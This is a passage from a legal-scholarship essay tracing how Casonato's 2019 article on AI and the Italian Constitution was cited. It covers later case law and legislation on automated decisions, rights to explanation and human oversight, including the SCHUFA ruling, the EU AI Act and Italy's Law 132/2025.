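Four legal scholars who cited the May article in 2020 and 2021 used it mainly as a survey. None disputes its argument in the notes where they cite it. Donati cited it only on what AI is, and the others used it more broadly.

### A survey for other people's footnotes

The most favourable citation is in Stradella's *AI, tecnologie innovative e produzione normativa*, a 2020 article about using AI to make law, which calls Casonato's article "fundamental", along with D'Aloia's and Simoncini's. Her note supports the point that lawyers have to worry about which data an AI system uses, how good the data are, and how far the system magnifies existing stereotypes, rather than Casonato's thesis about decisions. Later she suggests that a system designed from the start to respect fundamental rights could correct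 the prejudices of human judges. She does not present this as an objection to Casonato, who could accept it as long as a judge still decided.

Writing in September 2020, Groppi briefly lists the constitutional topics that AI affects and refers readers to other works for the rest. Among Casonato's many writings, she picks the May 2019 article as a synthesis of the different aspects, but in the same sentence she describes a new volume edited by Ugo Ruffolo as the most complete Italian text on AI and law. She is also the only one of the four who credits Casonato with a particular idea, the right to a human decision.

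Salazar cites the article twice in *Judex ex machina?*, once in a note on the spread of systems that collect and process data and once in a note recommending it as a broad overview of the legal risks and advantages of AI. Her subject is software that forecasts the outcome of lawsuits. She compares a trial to the weather, where a small change at the start can alter everything later. An Italian judge who doubts that a statute is constitutional can send the question to the Constitutional Court, which may strike down the rule the forecast relied on. She cites Luciani for the claim that nobody can train an algorithm to doubt.

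Martire's *Human in the loop* (2024), Romano's *La sfida logica (ed ontologica) dei principi costituzionali dinnanzi al linguaggio dell’AI* (2025) and Negri's *La dimensione costituzionale dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) cover much the same ground as the May article but do not cite it. All three cite Simoncini. Negri does cite a 2021 commentary on the draft EU AI Act that Casonato wrote with Barbara Marchetti. She uses it to argue that vague exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition by police could lead member states to apply the ban differently.

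Three articles are too few to show that scholars have stopped citing the May article, but they are consistent with the usual pattern of newer surveys replacing older ones. Simoncini's article is free to read and its title states its thesis, which may have helped it continue to be cited.

Some of Casonato's ideas reappear in this later work without his name. Casonato wanted to use Article 41 of the Constitution to limit data companies, and Romano applies the article's limits on private enterprise to AI providers and platforms. She adds an older argument that these limits are part of the freedom itself, so a company never had the freedom to harm dignity. The overlap is not evidence that Romano drew on Casonato, since any Italian constitutional lawyer would look first to Article 41.

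### The teachers' case

Courts and legislators have since repeatedly addressed automated decisions, but no document shows that they drew on Casonato. The GDPR already restricted such decisions when he wrote, and Simoncini was making a similar case. Any influence on judges would also be hard to detect, because a rule of Italian civil procedure bars them from citing legal authors in their judgments.

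The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, decided case 8472/2019 in December 2019, seven months after the article. Pirozzoli, in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il diritto*, wrongly dates the judgment to 8 April, before the article. That is the date of an earlier judgment in the same series, number 2270.

The dispute concerned the software for transferring teachers that Simoncini had examined. In 2018 the regional administrative court in Rome had ruled that computer procedures, even perfect ones, could never fully replace an official's own inquiry. This is close to Casonato's view that some objections to automation would still apply however much the technology improved.

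The Council of State was more welcoming and saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of administrative decisions, including discretionary ones, but it set conditions. People must be able to find out that a program is involved and understand its logic. A human must be able to check the result and confirm or overturn it. The program must not discriminate.

In the passage that Pirozzoli quotes, the duty to make the program "knowable" covers who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it decides, which priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. She reads the judgment as putting this transparency ahead of the developer's intellectual property.

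Casonato's February test would have ruled out replacing the official in important discretionary decisions. The Council of State allows the machine to be used in them, as long as someone has the power to overrule it. Casonato wanted the human part of the process to be significant, so the two positions differ a great deal where an official has the power to intervene but never uses it, though they may differ little in practice where an official really examines each case.

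The judgment also dealt with a program that was easier to explain, because the teachers' software followed rules that people had written and that someone could in principle set out. In 2021, in a dispute over the purchase of pacemakers, another section of the same court distinguished such programs from machine learning. *L'impatto dell'intelligenza artificiale in ambito giudiziario sui diritti fondamentali* (Formisano, 2024) quotes the passage, in which the court says that an ordinary algorithm applies parameters fixed in advance, while a learning system keeps working out new criteria for drawing inferences from data. If the system were a black box, an office could disclose all its code and still be unable to explain to a teacher why she had to move to another region.

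### Credit scores and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves companies an obvious way to avoid it. One company can calculate a score, and another can have an employee sign the refusal.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (C-634/21). A woman who had been refused a loan after a bad score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA answered in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would get no explanation, since the agency would say it had made no decision and the lender would not know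 how the score was calculated.

If a bank turns down nearly everyone who scores below 90, the agency's score counts as the decision, even if an employee signs the letter. If employees regularly lend to people with lower scores after looking at their payslips, the score probably doesn't count as the decision. National courts have to establish which practice the bank follows.

This partly answers Simoncini's complaint that nobody can prove an official relied on the program alone. An applicant can now point to how a lender usually treats a given score, without showing what one employee was thinking. She still needs access to the lender's records, or a court willing to order it.

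The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects. That brings Article 22 closer to the protection Casonato wanted, but its three exceptions remain.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would list the cases in which a company may make decisions by computer alone. It would allow an automated decision where a contract requires the decision, even if a person could make it. Under the current wording, a company has to argue that automation is necessary, and the availability of a person is a good reason to think it is not. The proposal would remove that objection and so weaken the case for a right to a human decision in banking and insurance.

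### What counts as an explanation

The court addressed what explanations must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated check found her credit too weak. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the secret against her right.

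This is very nearly the right to an explanation that Casonato proposed in December 2019, though his also covered private decisions made by a human. The court was interpreting a GDPR provision about automated decisions, so its ruling does not cover an applicant whom a bank manager turned down after assessing the application herself.

The ruling also restricts black-box models less than it seems to. An agency can rerun its model with one fact changed and report that the customer would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. That explanation is true and useful to her, but the agency can give it without knowing why time at an address affects the model's result. The court does not require the interpretable models that Rudin recommends.

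Formisano wants Italian law to go beyond the European standard of a right to an explanation and move towards what he calls algorithmic "translatability", which he bases on the Constitution. He asks whether such a right would bind only public bodies or private ones too.

### The three rights in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. Negri finds three rights in it: the right to know whether one is dealing with a human or a machine (Article 50), the right to an explanation of individual decisions (Article 86), and the right to human control over the technology (Article 14). These match the three new rights listed in the abstract of Casonato's December 2019 essay almost one for one, though less closely in what each article gives a person.

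Article 50 comes closest to the right Casonato defended. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Some systems that the law authorises for detecting crime are exempt. The rule directly addresses Casonato's worry about people who confide in robots.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a human made with AI's help. But it is limited to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the courts.

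Article 14 is the weakest match, and Negri stretches the term by calling it a right. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. This protects people indirectly, but a rejected job applicant cannot use Article 14 to demand that a human take the decision again.

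Romano traces this way of regulating to business risk management, where companies map their processes to improve them. Users of some high-risk systems must themselves assess the effect on fundamental rights, and she fears that this assessment will become paperwork. Negri objects that the Act does not guarantee a fair procedure to people who suffer a bad decision. They can complain to a supervisory authority, but this does not give them a right to have someone reconsider the case.

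Negri also doubts that human oversight works, for much the same reason as Simoncini. She thinks the main danger is that officials stay in place but let the system steer them. Martire makes a related point with a pun on "loop", which can also mean a noose, so the human in the loop may be the one who is caught. The experiment with Italian and German recruiters and bankers gives these doubts some support.

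Negri also worries that if human review is expensive, companies may use less data and simpler systems to keep it manageable. She treats this as a loss of sophistication, but Casonato might welcome it, since a bank that switched to a simpler model could explain its refusals.

The Act moves in the direction Casonato wanted on consent. Article 5 bans some practices outright, including manipulative techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the user consents. Martire compares this rule to Article 188 of the Italian code of criminal procedure, which forbids gathering evidence by methods that impair a person's free will or memory, even if the person agrees to them.

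It will be difficult to apply. In 1981, as Martire recounts, the Italian Constitutional Court struck down the crime of *plagio*, which consisted of bringing another person under one's total control. The court found no reliable way to tell persuasion, which is lawful, from suggestion. An authority that has to decide whether an app persuaded or manipulated its users will face much the same problem.

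Under the Act as adopted, most rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, including those on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for these uses, including Article 14, until as late as December 2027. Anyone relying on Article 14 therefore first needs to check which date applies to the system in question.

### Judges under Law 132/2025

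Italy's own AI law, Law 132 of 23 September 2025, came into force on 10 October 2025. Article 15 allows AI in judicial work but always leaves the judge to decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what order to make. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI for organising the courts and simplifying their work. The law also provides for training judges in AI, which Casonato had proposed in 2020.

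Of all these measures, Article 15 comes closest to what Casonato asked for. It makes the same distinction he did between assistance and substitution, but applies it more strictly. Casonato (2020) was willing to consider a more automated procedure for minor disputes, whereas Article 15 makes no exception for small claims or for decisions that follow an official table.

Article 14 of the same law allows public offices to use AI only as support and makes the official solely responsible for the outcome. This meets one of Casonato's four grounds for the right, that it must be clear who answers for a decision. It may also be hard on the official, who takes the blame for a mistake in a system she did not choose and cannot examine.

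Parliament could repeal Article 15 as easily as it passed it, but Casonato derived the need for a human judge from the Constitution, so his argument does not depend on the statute. A future law that allowed automated judgments would still have to survive review by the Constitutional Court.

Article 15 also leaves open how much of a judgment a program may draft. If a judge reads a program's draft, finds it plausible and signs it, she has formally taken every decision that the law reserves to her. Pirozzoli shares Casonato's fear that judges will come to follow the machine, and thinks this would threaten their constitutionally protected independence.
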